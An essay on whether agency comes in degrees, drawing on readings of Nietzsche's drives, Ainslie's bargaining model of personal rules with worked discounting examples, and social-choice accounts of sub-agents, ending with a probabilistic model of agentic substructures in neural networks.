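For a single act, the test looks all-or-nothing, because approval either survives or it doesn't. But Katsafanas also says that a person performs a genuine action "to the extent that" she meets the test, and he speaks of degrees of conflict between her reflective thought and her drives. He doesn't say how to measure either. We could ask how much approval she would lose. If the mother now rates her own conduct at 9 out of 10, learning about her jealousy might lower this to 7 or to 2. We could also count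 the motives she would accept. These measures could disagree, because she might accept three of her four motives and still lower her rating to 2 if the fourth appals her.

Katsafanas's view of drives creates a harder problem for the test. If jealousy can affect how the mother sees her daughter-in-law, it can also affect how she responds to learning that she is jealous. She might say that anyone would be jealous of a woman like that. She would still approve of her act, so it would count as unified, even though the jealousy influenced her as much as before. Katsafanas could reply that the mother doesn't know enough, because she hasn't realized that jealousy made her daughter-in-law seem vulgar. But this reply doesn't help with an alcoholic who understands his craving completely and is content with it.

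The two definitions also apply only to people who approve of what they are doing, so Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who hates his craving as he gives in to it, counts as neither unified nor disunified. The test therefore seems better at detecting self-deception than compulsion.

### Agency as a rare achievement

The philosopher Ken Gemes also thinks Nietzsche had a positive account of agency, but on his reading agency is harder to achieve. Miyasaki (2016), in *Feeling, Not Freedom*, explains that Gemes separates two questions about free will. The first is whether people could have acted otherwise, and so whether they deserve praise or blame. The second is what makes something an action rather than a mere doing. According to Gemes, Nietzsche dismissed free will in the first sense and accepted it in the second. On this view, an action comes from a strong, integrated self, which nobody is born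 with. Unity and personhood are "rare achievements to be gained by hard effort".

Miyasaki presents this account as dividing people into a few true agents and a majority of mere doers, which makes it an all-or-nothing view about persons. But people who make an effort usually approach their goal in steps, so the integration of drives that leads up to the threshold for true agency must come in degrees.

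Gemes also has to explain who integrates the self. If only an integrated self can act, then that self can't do the work of integrating itself. Miyasaki makes a related point about the poet Goethe, whom Nietzsche praised for having created himself. Some scholars take this praise as evidence that Goethe unified himself by an act of will. Miyasaki replies that Nietzsche also treats Goethe as a product of his century in the same passage, and writes elsewhere that nobody gives a human being his qualities, not even the person himself.

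Gemes could avoid the problem by allowing agency below the line. A slightly integrated person could then take a small step, which would make the next one easier. But she would already be an agent to some degree when she started, and the line would separate ordinary agents from excellent ones. This seems the most plausible version of the view, and it also avoids the conclusion that most people never do anything.

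### A strong hierarchy or a feeling of freedom

Miyasaki rejects all attempts to find real agency in Nietzsche. He notices that Nietzsche had two ideals that don't fit together well. The quantitative ideal is one of health, in which a strong hierarchy of drives makes a person efficient and increases her power. The qualitative ideal is a person who is "as manifold as whole", with many different drives that resist one another and keep her in tension. Such a person is likely to be weaker in some respects than someone with a single simple ambition.

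Miyasaki's solution is that Nietzsche valued the feeling of freedom but thought no real freedom lay behind it. People have this feeling when they overcome resistance, so those who feel it most look for opponents and tasks that might defeat them. As a result, they are often less free in practice. A strong hierarchy of drives is valuable mainly because it makes such a life possible.

Miyasaki applies the same idea to Nietzsche's "sovereign individual", a person who has earned the right to make promises. On his reading, this person has no special power to bring about what he promises. Social training has made his behaviour so regular that he can predict it, and he promises only what he can foresee himself doing. He differs from other people in degree, "not in kind", but the difference is in how intensely he feels free.

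Miyasaki relies partly on Nietzsche's quotation marks around words such as "free", which can be interpreted in other ways. Miyasaki also accepts that the sovereign individual can predict himself because his drives are in a firm order. This is a real difference between people, and it would count as a difference in agency under LessWrong's definition, which links agency to how well a being's goals predict its actions. Much of Miyasaki's dispute with Gemes is therefore about whether an order that nobody chose should be called agency. Feeling free is a poor guide to whether someone's drives are in such an order. The jealous mother felt free when she made up her mind, although her drives were deceiving her, and other people could be deceived in the same way.

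### Whether Nietzsche had a theory

All these readings depend on Nietzsche having had a theory of drives, but what he wrote may be too inconsistent to amount to one. In *Daybreak* (1881) he says that people can barely name even their cruder drives and know nothing of their strength. Yet in the same passage he says that a person's dreams change from night to night because different drives are active. Elsewhere in the book he suggests that we can tend our drives like a gardener and decide how much anger, pity or vanity to grow, but he also says that when we struggle against a drive, our intellect is only the tool of another drive. In some later passages he treats conscious thought as the opposite of drives, and in others as only a relation between them.

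Katsafanas attributes some of Nietzsche's contradictions about the will to a change of mind. He argues that before 1883 Nietzsche assumed that a will with causes would be no will at all, and that he later gave this up. But a change of mind doesn't remove contradictions within one book, and even in *Twilight of the Idols*, one of his last works, Nietzsche wrote that the will no longer moves anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche* is more optimistic, and credits later scholars with clarifying and deepening his theory of drives. A sceptic could answer that those scholars added the coherent parts of the theory.

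If the sceptic is right, we can still judge the accounts by Katsafanas and Gemes as proposals of their own, but those accounts could no longer rely on what Nietzsche said about Goethe or Wagner. The arguments from the alcoholic and the jealous mother would be unaffected, because they do not depend on Nietzsche's authority.

The dominance account would have a bigger problem, because it needs a way to tell where one drive ends and another begins. Nietzsche's list of drives doesn't provide one, since it runs from aggression to a drive for little conversations. The student alone at her desk has strengths of 4 for the essay, 3 for hunger and 2 for tiredness, so her drive to write is dominant. If we describe that drive as two drives, ambition and curiosity, with a strength of 2 each, hunger becomes the strongest, although nothing about the student has changed. Her alignment is still 4/9, since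 ambition and curiosity both favour writing. The result of Katsafanas's test also stays the same if we measure how much approval she would lose on learning what moved her, but it changes if we count the motives she would accept.

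## Bargaining between present and future interests

In *Picoeconomics* (1992) and *Breakdown of Will* (2001), the American psychiatrist George Ainslie describes a person as a population of interests that take turns controlling what she does. An interest, in his sense, is a set of tendencies that aim at the same reward. Two interests count as separate only if they prevail at different times, so that each has something to gain from blocking the other. This helps to tell one drive from another. The student's ambition and curiosity count as one interest because both lead her to write at the same hours. Her wish on Monday to finish an essay and her wish on Friday to go out count as two.

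A philosophical review of *Breakdown of Will* illustrates the problem with the example of someone like the American writer John Cheever. In the morning he plans to work in the evening, but in the afternoon he prefers to drink, and the plan fails. After enough such days he expects this, so he has to find a way to get through the hours when he will want the drink more than the work.

### Why preferences reverse

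Ainslie's explanation starts from how people value rewards that they have to wait for. In many experiments, the value of a reward falls quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones. The usual formula for this is

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here V is what the reward is worth to someone now, A is what it would be worth without a wait, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply the person discounts. If k is 1 per day, a reward loses half its value when it is a day away. People discount money far less steeply than that. *Choice bundling, unpacked* (Stein and Madden, 2021) uses a k of 0.003 per day as an illustration, which makes $1,000 a year from now worth $477. The curve is a hyperbola, so psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting.

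Suppose the student can either go to a party tomorrow, worth 60 units to her, or skip it and finish an essay three days from now, worth 100. With a k of 1 per day, the party is worth 60/2 = 30 today and the essay 100/4 = 25, so she goes to the party. Ten days earlier, the party was 11 days away and worth 60/12 = 5, while the essay was 13 days away and worth 100/14 = 7.1, so she planned to skip the party. The two values cross two days before the party, when each is worth 20. Her preference reverses although she has learned nothing new about either reward.

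Preferences do not reverse under exponential discounting, in which rewards lose a fixed percentage of their value with every day of delay. If that percentage were 30, the essay, which always comes two days after the party, would always be worth 49 units for every 60 that the party was worth, so she would prefer the party however far off they both were. Ainslie (2003) points out in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* that every other shape of curve sometimes predicts reversals.

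### Counting several choices together

Now suppose the same choice comes up every ten days. The student could compare one party with one essay, or all the parties with all the essays. The value of each series today is the sum of the discounted values of its rewards.

| Choices counted together | Value of the parties | Value of the essays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 35.0 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 37.7 | 36.3 |
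| 4 | 39.6 | 39.3 |
| 5 | 41.0 | 41.5 |

The parties are worth more in total until she counts five choices together, when the essays lead by half a unit. The party leads by 5 units in the first pair, but the essay leads in every later pair, by 7.1 to 5 in the second, and by the fifth choice these smaller leads add up to more than 5 units. Gradually increasing the number of choices she counts together therefore produces a sudden change in what she does, even though her k and the rewards stay the same.

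Psychologists use the term "choice bundling" for deciding a whole series of similar choices at once, such as repeated choices between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. If an exponential discounter prefers the smaller reward in one pair, bundling doesn't change that preference, because the smaller reward is ahead by the same proportion in every pair. With hyperbolic discounting, the larger reward is ahead in the more distant pairs, and its leads shrink so slowly that their sum never levels off. The larger reward therefore eventually wins if the series is long enough, but the series might have to be longer than a lifetime.

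### Personal rules as bargains

The student has no obvious reason to count the choices together. She could go to this party and skip the next four, which would suit her best. Some psychologists have argued that people indulge more when they see similar choices ahead, because they expect to behave better next time.

Ainslie's answer is that she treats her present choice as a test case. If she goes to this party, she has reason to expect to go to the next ones too, since they will look just as attractive a day beforehand. With a personal rule, such as "no parties before a deadline", every choice tests whether the rule holds. The following table shows what the possible outcomes of five choices are worth to her today.

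| This time | The next four times | Total value today |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Essay | 46.5 |
| Essay | Essay | 41.5 |
| Party | Party | 41.0 |
| Essay | Party | 36.0 |

These totals are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if both cooperate. The student gains 5 units by going to this party, whatever she does later, but she does worse by always going than by never going. The other players are the student herself on later occasions, when she will face similar payoffs.

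People who play the game repeatedly can cooperate because each responds to what the other did before. The student similarly uses her past choices to predict her later ones. The comparison is imperfect, because she can't go back and punish herself for a party she has already enjoyed. She holds back only because she already cares about the later essays, though less because they are further off.

How much she must trust herself depends on how much is at stake. Suppose she faces this choice and nine later ones like it. Finishing the nine later essays is worth 8.2 units more to her today than going to the nine later parties, and skipping this party means losing 5 units. Skipping is therefore worthwhile only if it raises her chance of keeping the rule on each later occasion by more than 0.61. If she expects to keep it with probability 0.9 after skipping the party and 0.2 after going, the difference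 is 0.7, so she skips the party.

One lapse can end such a rule. Suppose she goes to a party anyway, and afterwards thinks that even if she skipped the next one, the probability of her keeping the rule would be only 0.7. The difference is now 0.5, which is too small to stop her from going to the next party as well. That gives her still less reason to trust herself. A single drink can end an alcoholic's resolution in the same way, although the drink itself may do little harm.

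The model also explains why people prefer rules with clear boundaries, such as "never drink." Someone who resolves to "drink moderately" can argue every evening about what counts as moderate. An exception for a sister's wedding is fairly safe, because it gives little reason to expect another exception next week. After a lapse, people may give up on one area to protect the rest of their rules. Someone may stop trying to control her temper, for example, but still never miss a deadline. Rules are weakest near the end of a series of choices. Skipping the last party before graduation would not protect any later essay, so the student should expect to go. But then skipping the party before it cannot protect the last essay either, and the same reasoning can apply to each earlier party.

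### Experiments on bundling

Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, tested whether eight rats would choose a larger, later reward more often when one choice determined a series of rewards. One lever immediately delivered an amount of sugar solution that varied between 25 and 150 microlitres, and the other delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. In half of the 72 sessions, a press brought the chosen reward once. In the other half, it brought the same reward three times, at six-second intervals, without another choice. The rats chose the larger, later reward more often when each choice brought three rewards, mainly when the immediate amount was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres. The difference was clear in the first half of the experiment (p < 0.001) and weaker in the second (p = 0.03).

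In Stein and Madden's experiment, 252 adults made imaginary choices online between $500 now and $1,000 later. The researchers changed the delay after each choice until they found the wait at which a person valued the two options about equally. They then split the same totals into three or nine instalments, so that larger sums could not explain a greater willingness to wait. The average wait for the first payment rose from 266 days with one payment to 443 with three and 715 with nine.

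These averages are close to what the formula predicts. Someone who will wait 266 days for a single payment has a k of 1/266 per day, so the formula predicts that she will wait about 407 days with three instalments and 653 with nine. Stein and Madden found no significant difference between the predicted and observed waits, but people varied too much for the study to show that the two were equivalent.

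Most of bundling's effect may also come from the first few instalments. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, studied 302 smokers and adjusted the delays to each person's discount rate. Bundling made both delayed gains and delayed losses weigh more, with a larger effect on losses. Nine instalments did not work significantly better than three, though the researchers suspect their measure was too coarse to detect a difference.

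All three experiments tied the rewards together by design. The rats didn't need a rule, since a single press determined the next three rewards. These results support the claim about discounting, but a test of bargaining needs people who remain free to choose differently next time.

Two experiments came closer to this, one by Kirby and Guastello and the other by Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues. The second, reported in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, compared 30 smokers with 30 non-smokers over four choices about money, two weeks apart. The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* describes three groups in each experiment. One group chose freely every time, another had to make one choice for the whole series, and a third chose freely every time after being told at the start that their first choice would usually predict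 their later ones. People discounted delayed rewards less after this suggestion, and less still when they had to choose for the series.

The suggestion is the best evidence for Ainslie's mechanism, since only the participants' expectations about themselves linked one choice to the next, but the evidence is weak. Stein and Madden report that in Kirby and Guastello's experiment the suggestion significantly affected choices about food but not about money. Participants may also have guessed from the suggestion which answer the experimenters hoped for.

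### What bargaining may leave out

Michael Bratman, whose theory of policies Millgram attacked, thinks Ainslie's model neglects the role of intentions. Someone who has decided to skip parties before deadlines normally treats the matter as settled, and does not add up the value of five essays whenever an invitation arrives. Bratman also doubts that this total gives her a reason to stay in. If skipping this party is only a sign that she will skip later ones, skipping it for that reason looks like avoiding the doctor because people who see doctors tend to be ill.

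On Ainslie's account, skipping the party is both a sign that the student will keep her rule and a cause of her keeping it, because she will remember it next time and trust herself more. That seems right for someone who has a record to look back on. When she first adopts the rule, however, her confidence has to come from something else, most likely from having made a decision she means to keep. If so, intentions supply some of the trust that bargaining requires. The experiments can't distinguish between the two accounts, because participants who heard that their first choice would predict the rest may have made a plan for all their choices.

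Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, also limits what bargaining has to explain. He distinguishes resolve, which works through self-prediction, from suppression and habit. A student who forces herself not to think about the party is using suppression, and the strain of doing so is what people usually call effort. His account of resolve is therefore compatible with the fact that self-control often feels like hard work.

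Another objection is that the discount curve may not be a simple hyperbola. Many economists instead use a quasi-hyperbolic curve, in which any delay takes off a fixed share of a reward's value and each further day takes off a constant percentage. This curve also predicts preference reversals. Stein and Madden could not test it because their task gave only one number for each person and bundle size. They defend the simple hyperbola by arguing that it usually explains most of the variation in people's choices with the fewest adjustable numbers.

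Ainslie replies in *"Eyes Open" Self Control* that hyperbolic curves have relatively high tails, so distant rewards keep enough value to motivate a person to follow a rule. A calculation suggests that he is right about the tails, but that curves other than hyperbolas can have them too. Suppose the party is tonight, the essay still comes two days later, and any delay takes off 40 per cent at once. If each day then takes off another 1 per cent, the party wins a single choice by 60 to 58.8, but the essays win over two choices by 112.0 to 92.6. If each day takes off 20 per cent instead, the party wins by 60 to 38.4, and no number of later essays can make up the difference. A personal rule therefore depends on how much a person cares about distant rewards.

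### What the model grades and what it makes a switch

In Ainslie's model, three things are matters of degree: how steeply a person discounts future rewards, how many later choices she thinks depend on the current one, and how much she trusts herself. Which interest prevails in a single choice is all-or-nothing, since the student either goes to the party or stays in.

We can infer little about agency from this switch, though, because any choice between two exclusive options must change abruptly at some point, even if its causes change gradually. In Stein and Madden's averages, the acceptable wait rises steadily with the number of instalments, but someone with exactly the average values who faced a 400-day wait would take the $500 when payment came as a single sum and wait for the $1,000 when it came in three instalments.

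The collapse of a rule is a more substantial switch because what the student does affects how much she trusts herself, which affects what she does next. Two students with the same k and the same parties can therefore behave in opposite ways because one of them lapsed last month. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* accepts this and holds that incentives alone do not determine what a person will prefer.

Yet neither switch turns a non-agent into an agent. When the student goes to the party, she is acting for a goal of her own, and Ainslie's model has no separate faculty of will that could have failed to act. Keeping a rule lets her carry out plans she would otherwise abandon. This ability comes in degrees, since she can keep some rules and not others, or keep them for a month or for years.

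Keeping a rule also doesn't require her interests to agree. Each time she skips the party, it is still worth more than that one essay, 30 to 25. The rule works by making later essays depend on her present choice, so it works only when the conflict recurs. If hunger and ambition conflict only once, no later choice depends on this one, and what she does must depend on some other way of combining them, such as an aggregation rule.

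## When conflicting preferences add up to one agent

Suppose a fox can spend the next hour in one of three places. The yard has a bowl of dog food and a dog. The hedge has a few berries and thick cover. The shed is empty, but the fox has never been inside it. Three drives are active, and each ranks the places differently.

| Drive | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Yard | Hedge | Shed |
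| Fear | Hedge | Shed | Yard |
| Curiosity | Shed | Yard | Hedge |

Perhaps the simplest aggregation rule is majority choice, under which the fox prefers one place to another if at least two of its three drives do. Hunger and curiosity favour the yard over the hedge, hunger and fear favour the hedge over the shed, and fear and curiosity favour the shed over the yard. The fox's preferences are therefore circular, and if it acted on them it would keep walking from place to place until it was exhausted.

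Preferences are *transitive* if anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Each drive's ranking is transitive, but the fox's preferences are not. It is hard to say what the fox is trying to achieve, because wherever it is, it would rather be somewhere else. It could stop walking by comparing two places and then comparing the winner with the third, but its destination would depend on which two it compared first. It goes to the shed if it first compares the yard with the hedge, and to the yard if it first compares the hedge with the shed.

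If someone ties up the dog, fear still ranks the hedge first but now ranks the yard above the shed. Hunger and fear then both favour the yard over the shed. This small change in one drive makes the fox's preferences coherent, because majority choice now produces the transitive order yard, hedge, shed.

The drives disagree as much as before, though. They still have three different favourites and split two to one on every pair of places. But the pattern of their disagreement has changed. At first, each place was some drive's last choice. Now no drive ranks the yard last, so if we line up the places with the yard between the hedge and the shed, every drive prefers places closer to its favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and when an odd number of drives have them, majority choice never goes in a circle.

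Circles are also fairly rare with three drives and three options. The drives' rankings can combine in 216 ways, and only 12 produce a circle. Swapping two neighbouring options in any one drive's ranking ends the circle in all 12 cases.

### Circular choices in people

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, looked for the same pattern in individual people. He asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time and on separate occasions. From best to worst, the partners ranked A, B, C in intelligence, B, C, A in looks, and C, A, B in wealth. The students could not call any pair a tie.

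Seventeen students, or 27 per cent, preferred the first partner to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. May explained this as majority choice within one person, with each student choosing whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria.

If all the students had tossed coins, about eight would have chosen in a circle in this direction and about eight in the opposite one. All 17 circles went the same way, so chance is a poor explanation. But each student chose only once from each pair, so we can't tell whether any would have repeated the circle, and the choices had no consequences. Andreas Papandreou, who presented his own experiment at the same conference as May in 1952, found no evidence against transitivity.

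May concluded that utility theory, which represents preferences by numbers, cannot even approximate people's preferences in many economic situations. His experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because 45 of the students chose consistently even though they faced the same conflict between criteria. Perhaps they cared about one criterion much more than the others.

Later experiments dealt with some of these doubts. People sometimes choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the gamble they rejected. Their preferences may be intransitive, or they may only choose and set prices in different ways. Starmer, Loomes and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, designed an experiment in which neither this difference nor the method of payment could produce systematic violations of transitivity, and still found them.

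Circular choices are only weak evidence of competing drives, because a single criterion can also produce them. For example, three lotteries might each pay one of three amounts with equal chances. The first pays 2, 4 or 9 dollars, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first has a 5 in 9 chance of paying more than the second, the second has the same chance of paying more than the third, and so does the third against the first. Someone whose only criterion is which of two lotteries is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a circle. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries on this principle and found that a circle can be the most common pattern of choice.

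### What Arrow's theorem adds

Majority choice might simply be a bad rule, and a better one might always produce a transitive order. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is harder than it looks. Suppose that there are at least two drives and three options, that the rule accepts any combination of rankings, and that it always produces a transitive ranking of all the options. Arrow added two conditions:

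- If every drive ranks X above Y, then so does the whole.
- How the whole ranks X against Y depends only on how the drives rank X against Y, and not on where they place any other option.

He showed that a rule can satisfy all this only if it is a dictatorship, in which the whole always prefers what one particular drive prefers.

The theorem allows for a ruling drive, which the most common reading of Nietzsche says an agent needs, but it also leaves other options. One is to give up the second condition. Suppose we give each place two points for every drive that ranks it first and one point for every drive that ranks it second. While the dog is loose, all three places get three points each. When someone ties up the dog, the yard gets four, the hedge three and the shed two. Points always produce a transitive order, but the yard has moved ahead of the hedge even though no drive has changed its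 ranking of the two. This may be a flaw in an election, where it gives voters a reason to misreport their rankings, but it is less clear why it should disqualify a fox from being one agent.

Drives can also avoid the problem if they never disagree in the pattern that causes it. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter from Stanford University, uses single-peaked preferences to construct voting rules that would fail if voters could rank the options in any order. An animal's drives may have a similar structure. For example, if its options differ mainly in distance from its burrow, each drive may favour a particular distance and rank the others by how close they are to it.

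### Weighted sums

Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only each drive's ranking of the options. A rule that also uses the strength of each preference can easily avoid circles. For example, we can give each drive's preference for each place a number, called its utility, and add up the numbers for each place.

| Place | Hunger | Fear | Curiosity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
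| Hedge | 4 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| Shed | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

The drives rank the places exactly as they did when majority choice went in a circle, but the fox now prefers the shed to the yard and the yard to the hedge. More generally, we can give each drive a weight and define the utility of an option x for the whole as

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + w₃u₃(x)

If U is higher for the shed than for the yard, and higher for the yard than for the hedge, it must be higher for the shed than for the hedge, because the values of U are numbers. This is true however strongly the drives disagree. Conflict alone therefore doesn't make an agent incoherent, because coherence also depends on the aggregation rule.

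A gradual change in a drive can also produce a sudden change in behaviour without affecting coherence. If we raise the weight on fear from 1, the fox goes to the shed until the weight reaches 1.5, and to the hedge after that. Its preferences are transitive both before and after the switch.

But the weights must stay fixed while the fox makes its choices. Suppose it gets hungrier in the hedge, where there are only berries, and more afraid in the shed, where it has no way out. In the hedge, with the weight on hunger doubled, the yard wins 25 to 18. In the yard, with equal weights, the shed wins 16 to 15. In the shed, with the weight on fear doubled, the hedge wins 24 to 22. The fox goes in a circle again, although it always chooses by a weighted sum.

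The economist John Harsanyi gave a further reason to use weighted sums in 1955. He proved that if the members and the whole all maximise expected utility, and the whole shares any preference that all its members hold, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) reports Philippe Mongin's finding that the theorem fails when the members have different beliefs. They may then agree for reasons that can't all be right, which Mongin called spurious unanimity.

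For example, two sub-agents might both favour opening a box. One wants food, the other wants a toy, and each is 90 per cent sure that the box contains what it wants. If each gains 1 from getting what it wants but loses 0.6 whenever the box is opened, both expect a net gain of 0.3. But if the agent they form thinks food and a toy are each 50 per cent likely, it expects each sub-agent to lose 0.1, so it should leave the box closed even though both favour opening it. This is a problem for theories that build a person from sub-agents with their own beliefs. It doesn't arise for a drive like hunger, which has no beliefs about what is in the box.

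Coherence is still a weak standard for agency. An alcoholic who always ranks a drink above everything else has transitive preferences, but he was the standard example of someone whose ruling drive does not make him a good agent. May's 17 students had circular preferences among imaginary spouses, but they were still agents, because a person with circular preferences about a few options can pursue most of her goals without difficulty.

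### Unanimity and missing preferences

A system might make a change only when all its parts favour it, instead of adding up their utilities. The researcher John Wentworth once argued that such a system can be perfectly rational without a single utility function. He later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell, explains both positions using the example of two friends sharing a pizza. The table shows each friend's utility for each topping.

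| Friend | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

David and John have one pizza, and strangers offer to swap it for others. They accept a swap only if both prefer the new topping. They would trade mushroom for pepperoni. They would not trade mushroom for anchovy, because John would refuse, or anchovy for pepperoni, because David would refuse. When they disagree about which of two toppings is better, they keep the one they have.

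Economists call such preferences *incomplete*. This is different from indifference, which means valuing two toppings equally. If the pair valued mushroom and anchovy equally, and also anchovy and pepperoni, they would have to value mushroom and pepperoni equally, but they both prefer pepperoni. So no utility function can describe the pair's preferences. But their preferences never go in a circle, so nobody can get them to accept a series of swaps that leaves them worse off than when they started.

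Wentworth was originally interested in financial markets, which also seem hard to exploit but may have no utility function as a whole. He argued that any system that cannot be exploited but has incomplete preferences behaves like a committee of this kind. This offers some support for thinking of a person as several sub-agents, but it shows only that a committee could produce the same behaviour. A person who is reluctant to give up what she has might also behave like this without having any sub-agents.

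Under the unanimity rule, completeness is a matter of degree. David and John agree on 8 of the 10 pairs of toppings. The fox's drives agree on none of the three pairs of places, so although its preferences contain no circle, the fox stays wherever it is, whether or not the dog is loose. Strong drives could therefore produce the kind of inactivity seen in depression without any drive towards doing nothing, though this doesn't show that depression works this way.

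### How a committee can become a single agent

Wentworth changed his mind because of the objection that committee members can make agreements with one another. The objection grew out of his public debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and a conversation the next morning, which *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* retells.

Before any offers arrive, John could agree to accept anchovy in place of mushroom if David agrees to accept pepperoni in place of anchovy. Together they would then rank the toppings sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese, and a utility function can represent this complete ranking. The agreement might be unfair if one kind of offer were much more common than the other, but they can correct for this by deciding at random whether each gives up his veto, with probabilities that leave the expected number of anchovy pizzas unchanged.

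Suppose that without their agreement, David and John would have had 30 mushroom pizzas, 30 anchovy and 40 pepperoni over 100 evenings. Under the agreement, ten mushroom pizzas become anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, which leaves 20 mushroom, 30 anchovy and 50 pepperoni. David's total utility rises from 200 to 210 and John's from 210 to 220.

*Why Not Subagents?* concludes that a group of sub-agents has an incentive to keep making such agreements until it behaves like a single agent with one utility function. On this view, a divided system can become unified in steps that each make its members better off. But the argument assumes that the members agree about which offers are likely. It also assumes that they ignore the future when they accept or refuse a swap but plan ahead when they make the agreement. The post lists both problems and suggests that evolution or a designer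 might settle the agreement beforehand. That seems more plausible for an animal, since drives such as hunger and fear can't negotiate an agreement themselves.

A comment on *Why Not Subagents?* objects that the argument considers only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, which is to refuse any swap that a member dislikes at the time. The system could instead swap freely between options it has no preference between, but never accept something worse than an option it has already given up. If David and John swapped pepperoni for anchovy, they would then refuse to swap the anchovy for mushroom, because they both prefer the pepperoni they gave up to mushroom. This policy prevents one kind of loss without giving them a complete ranking.

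The objection that incomplete preferences need not make a system exploitable seems right. But David and John would still be better off with the agreement than with their vetoes. Sub-agents that can trust each other will often have a reason to become more unified, but they won't necessarily do so, and they may reasonably stop before they have a single utility function.

### Coalitions of sub-agents

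Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks a good theory of agency should not expect sub-agents to merge completely. In *Coalitional agency*, he treats an agent's goals as sub-agents that look after their own interests, and assumes the agent also has a goal of making its goals more systematic. These goals bargain with one another, and outside pressure affects the strength of each one's position. He offers this as a model of people, companies and countries as well as AI systems.

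Bargaining lets a weaker goal keep influence it gained earlier. Ngo says, for example, that his childhood goals still affect what he does, and he compares this to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and still protects their rights. An agent with a single goal is then an extreme case, in which every negotiation has ended in favour of systematising.

Ngo admits that it is speculative to suppose that sub-agents, especially simple ones, understand their situation. He also asks what would make their agreements binding, and tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's promises has less reason to expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. This resembles Ainslie's explanation of personal rules and has the same difficulty with an agent that has no record to rely on.

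In later work, Ngo argued that weighted sums are too rigid to describe a coalition. If two sub-agents share ten hours and both value every hour equally, maximizing a weighted sum gives all ten hours to whichever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, every division gives the same total. Ngo prefers procedures that give each sub-agent a reason to be honest, such as letting one divide the hours and the other choose. But this rigidity depends on every hour having equal value. If h hours are instead worth the square root of h to each sub-agent, and one has twice the weight of the other, the weighted sum is highest when the first gets eight hours and the second gets two.

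One critic replied that such a coalition is unstable, because its members could pick a leader at random and let it decide everything. The result would be an ordinary agent with one set of goals. Ngo answered that random leadership usually leaves everyone worse off than a good compromise. He conceded that coalitions are somewhat unstable, just as countries often become dictatorships, but thought that dictatorships tend to lose out to other countries in the long run.

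A small example supports Ngo's first point. Suppose each of two sub-agents gets 10 if it leads and nothing if the other leads, while a compromise gives both 7. If they toss a coin to choose the leader, each gets 5 on average, so both do better with the compromise. But an agent that adds up their utilities would also choose the compromise, because 14 is more than 10. So Ngo has a good reason not to expect one member to rule, but he hasn't shown that the coalition can't become a single agent with one utility function. For that he needs his other claim, that sub-agents may lie about their utilities or break their agreements. That claim is plausible for companies and countries, but less so for drives such as hunger and fear.

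The same critic pointed out that a chess program can search for moves with a fixed scoring rule and no sub-agents, so cooperation between sub-agents can't be necessary for agency. Defining every agent as a group of smaller agents would also lead to an infinite regress. Ngo agreed that the division has to stop somewhere, and suggested that it ends with sub-agents so limited that it hardly matters whether we say they plan. One such sub-agent might only pick up a cup, with a utility of 1 for success within a second, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking the cup over. Agency would then diminish gradually as sub-agents get simpler, which fits the view that it is a matter of degree. Ngo's suggestion leaves open how such simple parts produce an agent that can plan for next year.

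### When every member gains

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) asked when every member of a group benefits from being part of it. They developed their model for neural networks such as language models, which assign probabilities to possible next words. In the model, an agent is a set of nonzero probabilities for a finite number of outcomes. These probabilities represent both what the agent expects and what it favours. The agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome, which is also what language models are usually trained to maximise.

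They compared two ways of combining members. The linear pool is the weighted average of their probabilities. The logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities together, after raising each to the power of that member's weight, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z

Here P(o) is the probability of outcome o in the pool, the weights β add up to 1, and Z is the rescaling constant. A member gains if its expected welfare is higher under the pool's probabilities than under its own.

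Suppose two members with equal weights both favour spending the evening at home, but one prefers the cinema to the gym and the other prefers the reverse.

| Outcome | First member | Second member | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.938 |
| Cinema | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Gym | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.031 |

Each member has an expected welfare of −0.358 alone, −0.318 under the logarithmic pool and −0.445 under the linear pool. The logarithmic pool raises welfare because it multiplies the members' probabilities, which reduces the probability of any outcome that one of them strongly disfavours. The members and their disagreement are the same under both pools, so the difference in welfare comes only from the aggregation rule.

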